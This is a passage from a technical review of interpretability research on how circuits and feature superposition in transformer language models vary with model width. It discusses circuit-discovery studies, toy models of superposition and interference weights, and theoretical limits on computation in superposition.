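They concluded that larger models spread the same role over more heads instead of giving each head a more specialised role. The correlations are weak evidence for an effect of width. Pythia has only six models in this size range, and with six data points a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. Only the correlation for the greater-than task does. The averages also include circuits from early in training, when the models could not yet do the tasks. For indirect object identification, Pythia-70M had the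 smallest circuits, but it never learned to do the task.

Larger models also have more nodes that a circuit can include. Across the six models, the total number of heads and MLP layers has a correlation of about 0.9 with the number of parameters. If every circuit used the same fraction of its model's nodes, we would therefore see correlations at least as high as the reported ones. Comparing circuit sizes within the pairs of models that have equal numbers of nodes would avoid this problem and be more informative than all four correlations.

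### Newer comparisons across sizes

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, measured how concentrated circuits are by ablating the most important heads one after another until a model had lost 80% of its performance. The comparison included three Pythia models and three Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba:

| Model | Heads ablated, indirect objects | Heads ablated, repeated random tokens |
|---|---|---|
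| Pythia-160M | 5 | no working circuit |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 |

Venkatesh found that the number of heads whose loss destroys performance on indirect object identification did not rise steadily with model size in either family. This does not contradict Tigges and colleagues, who counted the nodes a model needs to keep most of its performance. The two counts can differ because a circuit of 50 nodes can fail when it loses two of them.

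Venkatesh attributes the contrast between the families to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of key and value weights. In the Qwen models, six or seven heads share each set, so damage to one set can disable all of those heads at once, whereas each Pythia head has its own set. The two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, as Venkatesh acknowledges, so this explanation needs to be tested on matched models.

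There are also reasons to doubt that these bottlenecks are circuits for the task. In the two larger Qwen models, the crucial head for indirect objects is in the first layer. Disabling that layer's heads also cut accuracy on questions about facts such as capital cities by more than 90%. A part that both tasks need may just prepare the input for later layers. Venkatesh also found no working induction circuit in Pythia-160M, although Tigges and colleagues found that the model's indirect object circuit depends on induction heads.

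*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) applies Wang and colleagues' head types to Pythia-1B and two OLMo models, which have different training data and, in one case, a different architecture. It concludes that the task does not necessarily depend on a head whose attention pattern is typical of some role. Tigges and colleagues partly guarded against this mistake by counting a head only if ablating it also lowered the logit difference.

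The same paper reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name only 57% of the time and so does not solve the task. Wang and colleagues reported 99.3%. The two teams presumably used different sentences, and the gap shows how much the test set affects even the first step of a comparison, which is establishing whether a model can do the task.

### Two circuits with almost no edges in common

All these comparisons assume that a model has one circuit for the task and that a good method will find it. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that this assumption is false. They trained a mask that switches edges of GPT-2 small on or off, with switched-off edges set to zero. After finding a circuit that did the task, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

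Both resulting circuits produced the right name every time. One had 1,158 edges and the other 1,289, and they shared 96, or 4.1% of their combined edges. Two random selections of these sizes would share about 46. Across 20 searches, only 11 of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in all of them. Circuits from searches without the penalty, which differed only in their random starting values, had 20 edges in common. Chen and colleagues got similar results for other tasks and for Pythia-160M.

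The two circuits had more nodes in common, with an overlap of 64.2%. This is weak evidence of a shared core, because each circuit used about 70% of all nodes, and two random selections of that size would overlap by about 54%.

Other search methods also gave unstable results. One method tests edges in a fixed order, and changing the arbitrary order of heads within a layer changed the circuit it found. The circuits from edge attribution patching varied with the names in the sentences, which should not affect the task.

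Chen and colleagues support these experiments with a proof that many circuits can explain the same behaviour. It has four steps:

1. Near the model's normal operation, each edge is assumed to add a fixed contribution to the logits for each test sentence. The effect of a circuit is then the sum of its edges' contributions.
2. The sums are rounded to a grid. If there are more possible circuits than grid points, at least two circuits must land on the same point and so have nearly the same effect.
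3. If some grid point holds more circuits than could all overlap heavily with one another, two of them must have few edges in common.
4. If the right answer leads by a wide enough margin, small differences in the logits do not change the prediction, so both circuits give the same answers.

The experiments are much stronger evidence than the proof. The proof's second step shows only that two circuits agree with each other, so the theorem has to assume separately that they agree with the full model. Its counting condition is also hard to meet. With one edge per head or MLP layer, as in the proof, GPT-2 small has 156 edges and at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. Each test sentence adds at least one number to match, and even a grid with two values per number has 2¹⁵⁶ points once there are 156 numbers. The guarantee therefore covers fewer than 156 sentences, although dividing the model into finer edges would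 extend it.

Chen and colleagues write that the number of possible circuits grows with depth and width, but in their formula it depends on the number of layers and heads. Widening the residual stream therefore increases it only if doing so adds heads. The 410-million and 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia models both have 408 edges by this count, so the proof gives no reason to expect more alternative circuits in the wider model.

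### How consistent and specific the circuit is

The circuit that researchers find can also depend on the sentences they use. The standard sentence mentions Mary first, then John twice. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports that in Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on this order scored 0.87 on such sentences but only 0.54 when the first two names were swapped. A circuit found on the swapped order scored 0.94 on its own sentences and 0.93 on the standard ones. With simple edge attribution patching instead of EAP-IG, the circuit found on the standard order scored 0.86 on the swapped sentences. So both the sentences and the search method affect whether a model seems to have one circuit or two.

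Li and Subramani studied six tasks, including indirect object identification, and found that circuits made of heads and MLP layers are consistent across examples but barely specific to their task. Ablating just the components that distinguished the indirect object circuit from another task's circuit lowered the model's accuracy on indirect objects only slightly. Ablating the components that the circuits shared caused most of the drop in accuracy. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 14 MLP layers and three heads, one of which mostly attended to a default token at the start of the text.

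Dividing the model into neurons did not help with indirect object identification. Neuron circuits were generally specific to their tasks, and ablating a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. But ablating the neuron circuit for indirect objects left accuracy on that task unchanged. This may be because the task depends mostly on attention heads, and the neurons that help them vary from one sentence to the next.

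If two models' circuits both consist largely of general-purpose parts, finding the same parts in both reveals little about how the models identify indirect objects. Li and Subramani interpret such parts more favourably, suggesting that models benefit from building a few general mechanisms and reusing them for many tasks. Wang and colleagues' induction heads, for example, serve as pointers in the indirect object identification circuit and predict repeated text elsewhere.

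There is also no natural cut-off for calling two circuits the same. Sun scored the importance of every edge in Gemma-2-2B and compared the rankings for 64 kinds of addition problem with different numbers of digits. With a rank correlation of 0.4 as the cut-off for equivalence, there was a single circuit for all addition. At 0.6 there were about five, and near 1 every kind of problem had its own. Any claim that a narrow and a wide model have different circuits depends on a similar choice, even if it isn't stated.

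### Comparing roles instead of edges

Chen and colleagues' results show that we can't infer different mechanisms from different lists of edges. If two searches in one model can return circuits that share only 4% of their edges, we can't learn anything about the effect of width by comparing two such lists from models of different widths. Their results are a weaker objection to comparing roles, as Tigges and colleagues do.

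The two circuits in GPT-2 small do not behave like independent mechanisms. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit and kept all the other edges, the model did no better than chance, even though 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. Either the 96 edges that the circuits share are essential, or the second circuit works only when most of the model is switched off. In both cases, the second circuit can do the task, but the model may not normally rely on it.

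Setting edges to zero can also create an algorithm that the full model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues intersected circuits and found one with only three edges that still chose the right name 86.7% of the time. It runs from the token embeddings through the first MLP layer into the values of head 10.7, one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers, and then to the output. The head's queries and keys receive no input in this circuit, so it presumably attends to every token equally. It would then lower the logit of "John" twice and that of "Mary" once, so the circuit would choose "Mary" by counting names, without S-inhibition heads or pointers.

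When both names occur twice in a sentence, counting how often each one appears gives a tie, but GPT-2 small still preferred the right name 77% of the time. A circuit that matches the full model on standard sentences but fails on these has not captured how the model does the task.

Stricter criteria also make circuits more alike. Choosing the right name is an easy target, since a circuit only has to score "Mary" above "John". When Chen and colleagues used another search method with this kind of target, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their edges. The figure rose to 34% when circuits had to reproduce the full model's probabilities for every token. They suspect that the additional shared edges serve general prediction rather than the task. That is possible, but the result shows that how much circuits differ depends on how much of the model's output they have to reproduce.

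On sentences of this form, Pythia models with widths from 768 to 2,560 rely on several of the same types of heads, which pass similar information in the same order. This is a narrower claim than saying that the models have the same circuit. Researchers could test whether the 410-million and 1.4-billion-parameter models do the task in the same way by exchanging the position signal and the name signal separately, as Wang and colleagues did in GPT-2 small, and comparing how far each one shifts the name movers' attention. They could then repeat the test on sentences in which both names occur twice. A clear difference would be evidence that the models use different algorithms, even if no search method ever produced a consistent list of edges.

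## Storing more features than the residual stream has dimensions

The 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 small's vocabulary alone outnumber its 768 residual stream dimensions by 65 to 1, so features have to share dimensions (superposition). This sharing changes the weights of every circuit that uses those features. Whether a wider stream reduces the sharing depends on how the model uses the added dimensions.

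### A network that packs features together

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this sharing in a very small network. Its input is a list *x* of *n* feature values. Each value is zero with some fixed probability (the sparsity) and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into *m* dimensions and then tries to recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

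Each column of *W* is the direction that represents one feature, and *b* is a list of learned constants. The loss is the squared error on each feature, multiplied by that feature's importance.

With 20 features, five dimensions and no sparsity, the network gave the five most important features perpendicular directions and did not store the other 15. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, beginning with the less important ones, which it placed in pairs pointing in opposite directions. A version without the ReLU never stored more than five features.

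Two features in a single dimension are enough to show why. Suppose that each is active with probability *p*, and that their importances are 1 and *I*, where *I* is at most 1. The network can drop the less important feature, or it can store the two in opposite directions, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. If only one is active, the sign of *h* shows which, and the ReLU sets the other output to zero, so the recovery is exact. If both are active, they partly cancel, and each output is too low by the smaller of the two values. The expected losses are

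$$\text{dropping: } I\left(\frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{packing: } (1 + I)\,\frac{p^2}{6}$$

where the dropping solution uses *b* to output the missing feature's average. For rare features, packing is far better because its loss depends on *p*². If both features are equally important, packing wins when *p* is below 57%. If one is a tenth as important as the other, *p* has to be below 16%. At the boundary, the best solution jumps from ignoring the second feature to storing it at full strength. Elhage and colleagues found similarly abrupt boundaries in trained networks.

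To measure how much room a feature gets, they defined its dimensionality as

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

where $\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores 1/2. The scores of all features add up to at most *m*, so width sets a budget. In a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, doubling the number of dimensions simply doubled the number of features learned. The wider network stored more features but separated them no better. This can continue only while the network has features left to add.

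A neuron can respond to several features even when the network has room to give each feature its own direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes networks where this happens. Random starting weights put several features on the same neuron, and some kinds of regularisation keep them there. Widening such a network would not necessarily separate the features.

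The toy model's features are mostly independent, but many features of real text occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that overlap between correlated features can improve recovery, because each feature adds to the other when both are likely to be present.

### The four-token head in two dimensions

The head that adds 2 to the logit of B after an A did only that when each of the four tokens had its own dimension. In two dimensions, the tokens can form opposite pairs, with A and C on one axis and B and D on the other:

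$$W_E = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & -1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_U = W_E^T, \qquad W_V = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_O = \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

The head still reads the A axis and writes 2 on the B axis, but its OV table is now

$$W_U W_O W_V W_E = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 & -2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -2 & 0 & 2 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

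with source tokens as columns and output tokens as rows, both in the order A, B, C, D. Attending to an A raises B by 2, as intended, and also lowers D by 2. Attending to a C lowers B and raises D.

The QK table changes in a similar way. If a C attending to an A scores 3, an A attending to a C must also score 3, and either token attending to another copy of itself scores −3. The head has therefore acquired a second rule, the mirror image of the first. Including the direct path, the two versions of the model predict:

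| Text | Four dimensions | Two dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| A D C | B (57%) | B (67%) |
| C D A | A (41%) | D (67%) |

On the first text, the interference happens to help, mainly by lowering the logits of A and D. On the second, it produces an unintended, confident prediction. How much this harms the model's predictions overall depends on how often such texts occur and what follows them. Training could limit the damage by pairing tokens for which the mirrored rule either seldom applies or is true.

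No choice of weights for this head can avoid the problem. The vector for C is the negative of the vector for A, so the head's output for C is the negative of its output for A. A wider stream would help, but a larger head dimension would not. An MLP neuron can distinguish A from C because it can respond only to positive values, so a network can still compute with features stored this way.

### Interference weights

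Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call unwanted entries like these interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, a note they describe as very preliminary. Even if researchers identify a model's features perfectly, many of the virtual weights between them are by-products of compressing the features into a stream with too few dimensions.

Interference can be defined in two main ways. Under the first definition, it is the difference between a weight in the model and its ideal value without superposition. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it doesn't raise the loss. These definitions can classify the same weight differently. If the ideal head only raises B after an A, the −2 for D is interference by the first definition. But it improved the prediction on "A D C", so it could count as a real weight by the second.

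Olah and colleagues reinterpret the toy network of Elhage and colleagues. They treat each feature's path from input to output as a tiny circuit that passes on the feature's value, and the entries of $W^T W$ as the virtual weights between features. They trained two copies of the network, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions, that differed only in their random seed. The real weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

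Their main evidence from a language model is that its weights resemble those in the toy model. An earlier study of one-layer transformers by Anthropic researchers compared the weights connecting a learned feature to the output tokens across two separately trained models, and found much the same pattern. The weights of a feature for Hebrew text were also distributed much like those in the toy model. For a feature that responds to base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits), the real weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap with a more complicated toy model of 128 features in 16 dimensions.

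The method of comparing two seeds could be useful for studying width. Direct-path and OV tables have tokens as their rows and columns, so researchers could compare a narrow model's tables with a wide model's without matching learned features. Entries that appear at both widths are more likely to belong to real circuits. However, interference weights became more structured in fully trained toy models, so agreement between two models would not prove that an entry belongs to a real circuit.

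One of the paper's examples closely resembles the four-token head. Suppose a network has to multiply each of two features by 2 but has only one dimension to store them in. It stores them in opposite directions, so a single weight of 2 multiplies both. Each circuit alone would need a weight of 2, so adding the two circuits' weights would give 4, not the network's actual weight of 2. Methods that split a model's weights into a sum of separate circuits may therefore fail when circuits share weights like this.

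*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tested a way of ranking weights on a toy model of this kind with 128 × 128 virtual weights. Keeping the most useful weights and setting the others to zero gave a lower loss than the full model had, so the interference weights in this toy model were increasing its loss.

In an actual transformer, removing interference left too many virtual weights to form a small, readable set of circuits. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, which traced the harmful connection from "IN" to "utions", also estimated how many virtual weights help. In a random sample, 47.6% lowered the loss on average. Most of these helped very little, and an estimated 2.4% of all virtual weights provided 90% of the total benefit. But reaching 99% would take 13.6%, or about 45 million virtual weights, in a model with only 2.9 million parameters. The paper suggests that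 tokens and learned features may be the wrong units, and that the same model could look much sparser with better ones.

### Circuits between learned features

Interference also influenced the design of one of the main methods for finding circuits in large models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) draws circuits whose nodes are learned features. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to imitate the model's MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and all later MLPs.

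For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns and normalisation fixed and add back whatever the transcoder gets wrong, so the final output matches the original exactly. The strength of the edge from feature *s* to feature *t* is then

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of *s* and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined weight of all direct paths between the two. Pruning the graph typically removes about 90% of the nodes while explaining 20% less of the behaviour.

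One prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features for the word's first letter, and these lead to a feature for saying "DAG". Suppressing the features for a word also weakened the features for its first letter, as expected from the graph.

A feature that is inactive on a prompt has an activation of zero, so all its outgoing edges disappear, however large its virtual weights are. In a text without a C, for example, the four-token head's mirrored rule would not appear in the graph. But each graph describes only one prompt, and to tell whether two models of different widths have the same circuit, researchers would need to know how features interact across many texts.

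When Ameisen and colleagues looked at virtual weights without a prompt, interference got in the way. They examined a feature that makes an 18-layer model say the name of a game, and many of its strongest connections had no clear relation to games. To correct for this, they multiplied each virtual weight $V_{ij}$ from feature *i* to feature *j* by a measure of how often the two are active together:

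$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

The correction gives zero for two features that never occur together. With it, many more of the game feature's top connections made sense, and a link to a feature for ultimate frisbee stayed near the top. But some tiny virtual weights also became large, which suggests that the correction partly replaces information about the model's weights with information about the text. It also handles inhibition poorly, because a feature that successfully suppresses another is rarely active at the same time as the one it suppresses.

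Graphs from two models could also differ because of the quality of their transcoders rather than the models themselves. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, while the largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and an error of 21.7%.

### Overlap and loss in wider streams

Random directions overlap less in a wider stream. As in the baseline for the composition score, their squared overlap averages 1/*m* in *m* dimensions. Training cannot lower this average by much. For *n* unit vectors, the mean squared overlap between pairs is at least

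$$\frac{n - m}{m(n - 1)}$$

according to a bound that Shi and colleagues review. With 50,000 directions in 768 dimensions, the minimum is only 1.5% below the random average. Training can still choose which features overlap. The four tokens in two dimensions reach the minimum of 1/3, since each overlaps completely with its opposite and not at all with the other two.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses this geometry to predict how loss depends on width. If a network stores all its features, most of its error comes from overlaps between them. Squared error grows with the squared overlap, so the loss should be proportional to 1/*m*. The paper tests this prediction on a version of the toy model with up to 10,240 features, using modified weight decay to control how many features the network stores.

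The loss was close to proportional to 1/*m* for several distributions of feature frequency when the network stored nearly all the features. When it stored only the most common ones, the loss came mainly from the features it dropped. If the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature was proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$ with α above 1, this part of the loss fell roughly as $1/m^{\alpha-1}$. Even in networks that stored nearly all the features, the loss fell faster than 1/*m* if α was above about 1.5, because poorly separated rare features then dominated the loss.

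Elhage and colleagues' networks used extra dimensions to store more features, while those of Liu and colleagues used them to reduce overlap. The two results are compatible. For *n* features in *m* dimensions, the minimum overlaps between one feature and all the others add up to (*n* − *m*)/*m*, or *n*/*m* − 1. Doubling the width at least halves this total if the number of features stays fixed, but leaves it unchanged if the number of features doubles too. A wider language model would therefore have cleaner circuits only if the number of features it stores grows more slowly than its width. The number of features active at once also matters, because features interfere only when they are active.

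Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), treating each token as a feature and each row of the unembedding matrix as its direction. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/*m*. They fitted the loss with

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha_m}} + L_0$$

where $L_0$ is the part that does not depend on model size, and obtained an exponent $\alpha_m$ of 0.91 ± 0.04. At that value, doubling the width removes about 47% of the part of the loss that depends on size. From published results on DeepMind's Chinchilla models, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

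Shi and colleagues caution that these measurements support an interpretation of the unembedding matrix but do not identify what makes the loss fall throughout the network. The match in overlaps is weak evidence because rows of random numbers would show the same 1/*m* pattern. The fitted exponent is more informative, but the wider models were usually deeper too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the loss due to limited depth may fall at a similar rate. If so, the fit cannot separate the effects of width and depth. A better test would hold depth fixed, change the width or the frequency of features, and check whether the measured interference predicts the change in loss.

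### How many features affect the output

A model may also store features that have little effect on its predictions. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, counted these and the more influential features in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They varied the size of the feature dictionary but kept the model's width fixed at 2,304 residual stream dimensions.

They used sparse autoencoders of seven sizes and counted a feature as represented if it was active on more than one token in 10,000. They counted it as causally used if a gradient-based estimate of its effect on the output passed a threshold. They chose the threshold so that 2% of the features in the smallest autoencoder passed, and used the same threshold for the others.

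| | Smallest dictionary | Largest dictionary | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary size | 16,384 | 1,048,576 | 64-fold |
| Represented features | 15,973 | 249,566 | 15.6-fold |
| Causally used features | 328 | 1,427 | 4.35-fold |

Most of the features that a larger dictionary adds therefore seem to have little effect on the output.

However, the size of the gap depends on the threshold. At thresholds of 0.3 and 0.1 times the original, the number of causally used features grew 12-fold and 21-fold, so the result failed a robustness test that Sarkar and Deka specified in advance. An appendix gives growth of only 4.0-fold to 4.7-fold for thresholds down to a quarter of the original, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. The number of these features also fell from 328 to 171 over the first three dictionary sizes before rising, possibly because larger dictionaries split one feature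 into several weaker ones.

Sarkar and Deka interpret the counts as estimates of a property of the layer itself, which they call causal dimensionality. It is the effective number of directions in the residual stream in which a small change alters the logits. If *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the stream, and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the average of $J^T J$, scaled to add up to 1, then

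$$\kappa = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

If the output were equally sensitive to *r* directions and unaffected by all others, κ would be *r*. κ cannot exceed the width of the stream.

Fitting a curve to the feature counts gave an estimate for κ of about 1,990, or 86% of the stream's width. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 545 to 5,130, well past the maximum possible value of 2,304. Several features can also point in nearly the same direction, so a count of features is not a count of dimensions. In a set of dictionaries that did not control how many features were active at once, 28,801 features passed the threshold.

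Sarkar and Deka also argue that causal dimensionality does not grow with model size, because Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B both had exactly 328 causally used features. They acknowledge that their method forces this number, since they set each model's threshold separately to select 2% of its 16,384 features. The distributions of scores did have similar shapes in the two models, but Sarkar and Deka tested only one dictionary size on the larger one. Computing κ directly from the derivatives in both models would be a more informative test. It would show whether the output is sensitive to more directions in the wider model, which has a 3,584-dimensional residual stream, although the difference in depth (42 layers rather than 26) could also affect the result.

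## How many small circuits fit in one network

A stored feature only has to be recoverable by later layers, but a circuit has to compute something new from its features. When a network has too many circuits to give each its own neurons, the circuits have to share neurons, which researchers call computation in superposition. This is harder than storing features because a stored feature causes interference only when it is active, whereas a circuit's weights stay in place when the circuit is idle and can pass on any noise that reaches them.

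The number of features a layer can store may grow exponentially with its size, but the number of separate functions it can compute grows at most roughly quadratically. Size here mostly means the number of neurons in an MLP layer, written *D*, rather than the width of the residual stream.

### The AND of every pair of features

Suppose *m* features are each 0 or 1, and a network has to compute, for every pair, whether both are active. One neuron per pair is enough, because $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is 1 when both features are active and 0 otherwise. For 1,000 features, that takes 499,500 neurons.

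Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, found a construction whose size grows far more slowly, provided that only a few features are active at once:

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features with weight 1, and give it a bias of −1. The neuron is then active whenever at least two features in its subset are.
2. To read off the AND of features 1 and 2, average all the neurons connected to both.

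If features 1 and 7 are active and feature 2 is not, a neuron connected to all three outputs 1, which is wrong for the pair (1, 2). But if only 5% of the neurons connected to 1 and 2 are also connected to 7, the average output of the neurons connected to 1 and 2 is 0.05, which is close to the correct value of 0.

When each feature has its own input dimension, the number of neurons grows only as $\log^8 m / \varepsilon^2$, where ε is the largest error allowed. When the features are themselves in superposition, it grows as $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon^2)$, where Õ leaves out constants and powers of log *m*.

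Several such layers in a row need more neurons, because errors from one layer could grow exponentially in later layers. Hänni and colleagues therefore put an error-correction layer after each computing layer. It returns the same features with less interference, but works only if *m* is at most about $D^{1.5}$. The network then needs $\tilde{O}(m^{2/3})$ neurons per layer for a fixed number of active features. (The paper's abstract also gives this figure for a single layer, although its theorem for that case requires only √*m*.) If we ignore logarithmic factors, a network with 10,000 neurons per layer could emulate a logical circuit with a million gates per layer, using twice as many layers as the circuit has.

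The logarithms are large at ordinary sizes. For 1,000 features, $\log^8 m$ alone is about 5 million, ten times the number of pairs. The theorem describes how the requirement grows, but it is of little use for estimating the requirement at that size.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a large enough layer with random weights makes all the pairwise ANDs readable. So if a combination of features can be read from a model's activations, that is only weak evidence that the model has a circuit for it.

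### A limit set by the number of weights

A counting argument gives a limit on this kind of sharing. Suppose a network must rearrange 1,000 features into a chosen order. There are 1,000! possible orders, and each needs different weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(1,000!), or about 8,530 bits. At 8 bits per weight, that is about 1,066 weights, so a single square weight matrix needs at least 33 neurons on each side.

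Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, apply this argument to a broad class of tasks, including chosen sets of pairwise ANDs. To compute *m′* outputs, a network needs at least on the order of $m' \log m'$ bits of weights and $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ neurons. Conversely, *D* neurons can compute at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{D^2}{\log D}\right)$$

outputs. The bound holds for any activation function or pattern of connections, and a version of it still holds if the network makes some mistakes.

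The single-layer construction for all pairs can beat this bound because its layer always computes every pair, with no choice of which ones to compute. Any selection happens in the readout, whose weights are not counted in the construction.

Adler and Shavit also give a construction that uses $O(\sqrt{m'} \log m')$ neurons, close to their limit. It makes no errors, and its layers can be stacked. When each input affects at most about the fourth root of the number of outputs (about 32 for a million outputs), the construction assigns each output a small group of neurons and sends both of that output's inputs to the whole group, where each neuron computes their AND. Inputs that affect more outputs need other methods.

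Ignoring logarithmic factors, a million outputs would take 1,000 neurons with this construction and 10,000 with that of Hänni and colleagues. But log *m′* is about 14 here, which is enough to cancel this tenfold advantage unless the constants are favourable.

### Embedding whole circuits

An AND gate is a very small circuit. A more general construction, first proposed in 2024 and corrected in 2025, embeds *T* separate circuits in one large network. Each circuit is a small MLP with *d* neurons per layer, and the large network has *D* neurons per layer, fewer than the *Td* it would need to keep the circuits apart. The construction rests on four assumptions:

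- Only *z* circuits are active on any input, and *z* is much smaller than *D*/*d*.
- An inactive circuit ignores small amounts of noise.
- All the neurons of an inactive circuit are at zero.
- The weights of different circuits are uncorrelated.

The embedding then works as follows:

1. Divide each layer of the large network into *d* groups of *D*/*d* neurons. The first neuron of every circuit goes into the first group, the second into the second group, and so on. Neurons of the same circuit therefore never share a large neuron.
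2. Copy each small neuron onto *S* large neurons in its group, so that any two circuits have at most one large neuron in common per group.
3. Read a small neuron's value by averaging its *S* copies.
4. Change the assignment from layer to layer, so that a circuit does not keep the same neighbours.

Let $E_t$ be the matrix that copies circuit *t*'s neurons into the large network, $U_t$ the matrix that averages the copies, and $w_t$ the circuit's own weights. From the second layer on, the large network's weights are the sum

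$$W = \sum_{t=1}^{T} E_t\, w_t\, U_t$$

where $U_t$ uses the assignment of the previous layer and $E_t$ that of the current one.

With *D* = 10,000, *d* = 10 and *S* = 5, each group has 1,000 neurons. Two circuits share a neuron in a given group with probability of about 5 × 5 / 1,000, or 2.5%. If they do, each picks up a fifth of the other's activation. The mean squared interference is 0.025 × 0.2² = 0.001, which equals *d*/*D*. A larger *S* makes collisions more frequent but weaker, so this average stays the same.

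### Three sources of error

Active circuits cause errors in other circuits that share their neurons. If *z* circuits are active and their activations have a typical size of 1, the mean squared error on an inactive circuit is *zd*/*D*.

**Propagation.** The next layer's weights act on these errors too. Each of the *T* circuits has an error of *zd*/*D*, its weights pass the error on, and an active circuit picks up a share *d*/*D* of the result. The total is

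$$T \cdot \frac{d}{D} \cdot \frac{zd}{D} = \frac{zTd^2}{D^2}$$

**Switching.** Noise can turn a neuron on when it would be off in its own circuit, or off when it would be on. This adds nothing important, because the other two estimates already assume that every neuron used by an active circuit passes on all its noise.

Propagated error is the largest of the three. It exceeds the overlap error by a factor of *Td*/*D*, which is above 1 whenever circuits have to share neurons. But it cannot appear in the first layer because the inputs contain no errors. With 10,000 circuits in the example network and ten of them active, the typical error is 0.1 after the first layer and about 0.32 after the second.

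In the propagation formula, only the factor *z* depends on whether the other circuits are active. Most of the error comes from the weights of idle circuits. This error is limited because a large neuron used only by inactive circuits stays at zero, so noise can enter the next layer only through the small share of neurons that active circuits are using. The mean-square error on active circuits then grows slowly, roughly in proportion to the number of layers after the first.

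The 2024 version lacked this protection. It placed the circuits in random directions of a residual stream, and it correctly estimated the noise from a single layer but not how noise builds up over several. Without suppression, the error grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{Td/D}$ per layer. In the example, this factor is √10, so the error grows a thousandfold over six layers. The correction did not overturn the first version's main conclusion, that the number of weights in the network limits how many circuits it can hold.

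### The capacity formula

For the average error to stay below the signal, $zTd^2/D^2$ has to be small. A network that must work for every circuit on every input needs a wider margin, because some combination of active circuits will be unlucky. If the errors are roughly normal, the largest of *N* errors is about $\sqrt{2 \log N}$ times the typical one. There are about $T^z$ combinations of active circuits, so log *N* is about *z* log *T*. The condition becomes

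$$\frac{z^2\, T \log T\, d^2}{D^2} \ll 1 \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad T_{\max} = \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{D^2}{z^2 d^2}\right)$$

The limit on the number of copies, *S*, leads to the same limit on *T*. No two circuits can share a pair of neurons in a group, and a group of *D*/*d* neurons has a limited number of pairs, so *S* can be at most about $D/(d\sqrt{T})$. In the worst case, a circuit overlaps with all *z* active circuits and has an error of *z*/*S*. Keeping this error below 1 requires *T* to be below $D^2/(z^2d^2)$.

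For circuits with ten neurons per layer and ten active at once, the formula gives these numbers:

| Neurons per layer | Circuits with separate neurons | Shared neurons, no constants or logarithms | Shared neurons, including log *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,400 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 88,000 |

At 1,000 neurons, sharing provides no benefit. The two simple counts, *D*/*d* and $D^2/(z^2d^2)$, are equal when *D* = *z*²*d*, so sharing starts to help near that size. With the logarithm included, it starts to help at about 6,500 neurons.

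Doubling the number of neurons makes room for about four times as many circuits if the number of circuits active at once stays the same. If the number of active circuits also doubles, the capacity doesn't change. A larger model may well use more circuits on each input, so the quadratic formula alone does not show that larger layers hold many more circuits.

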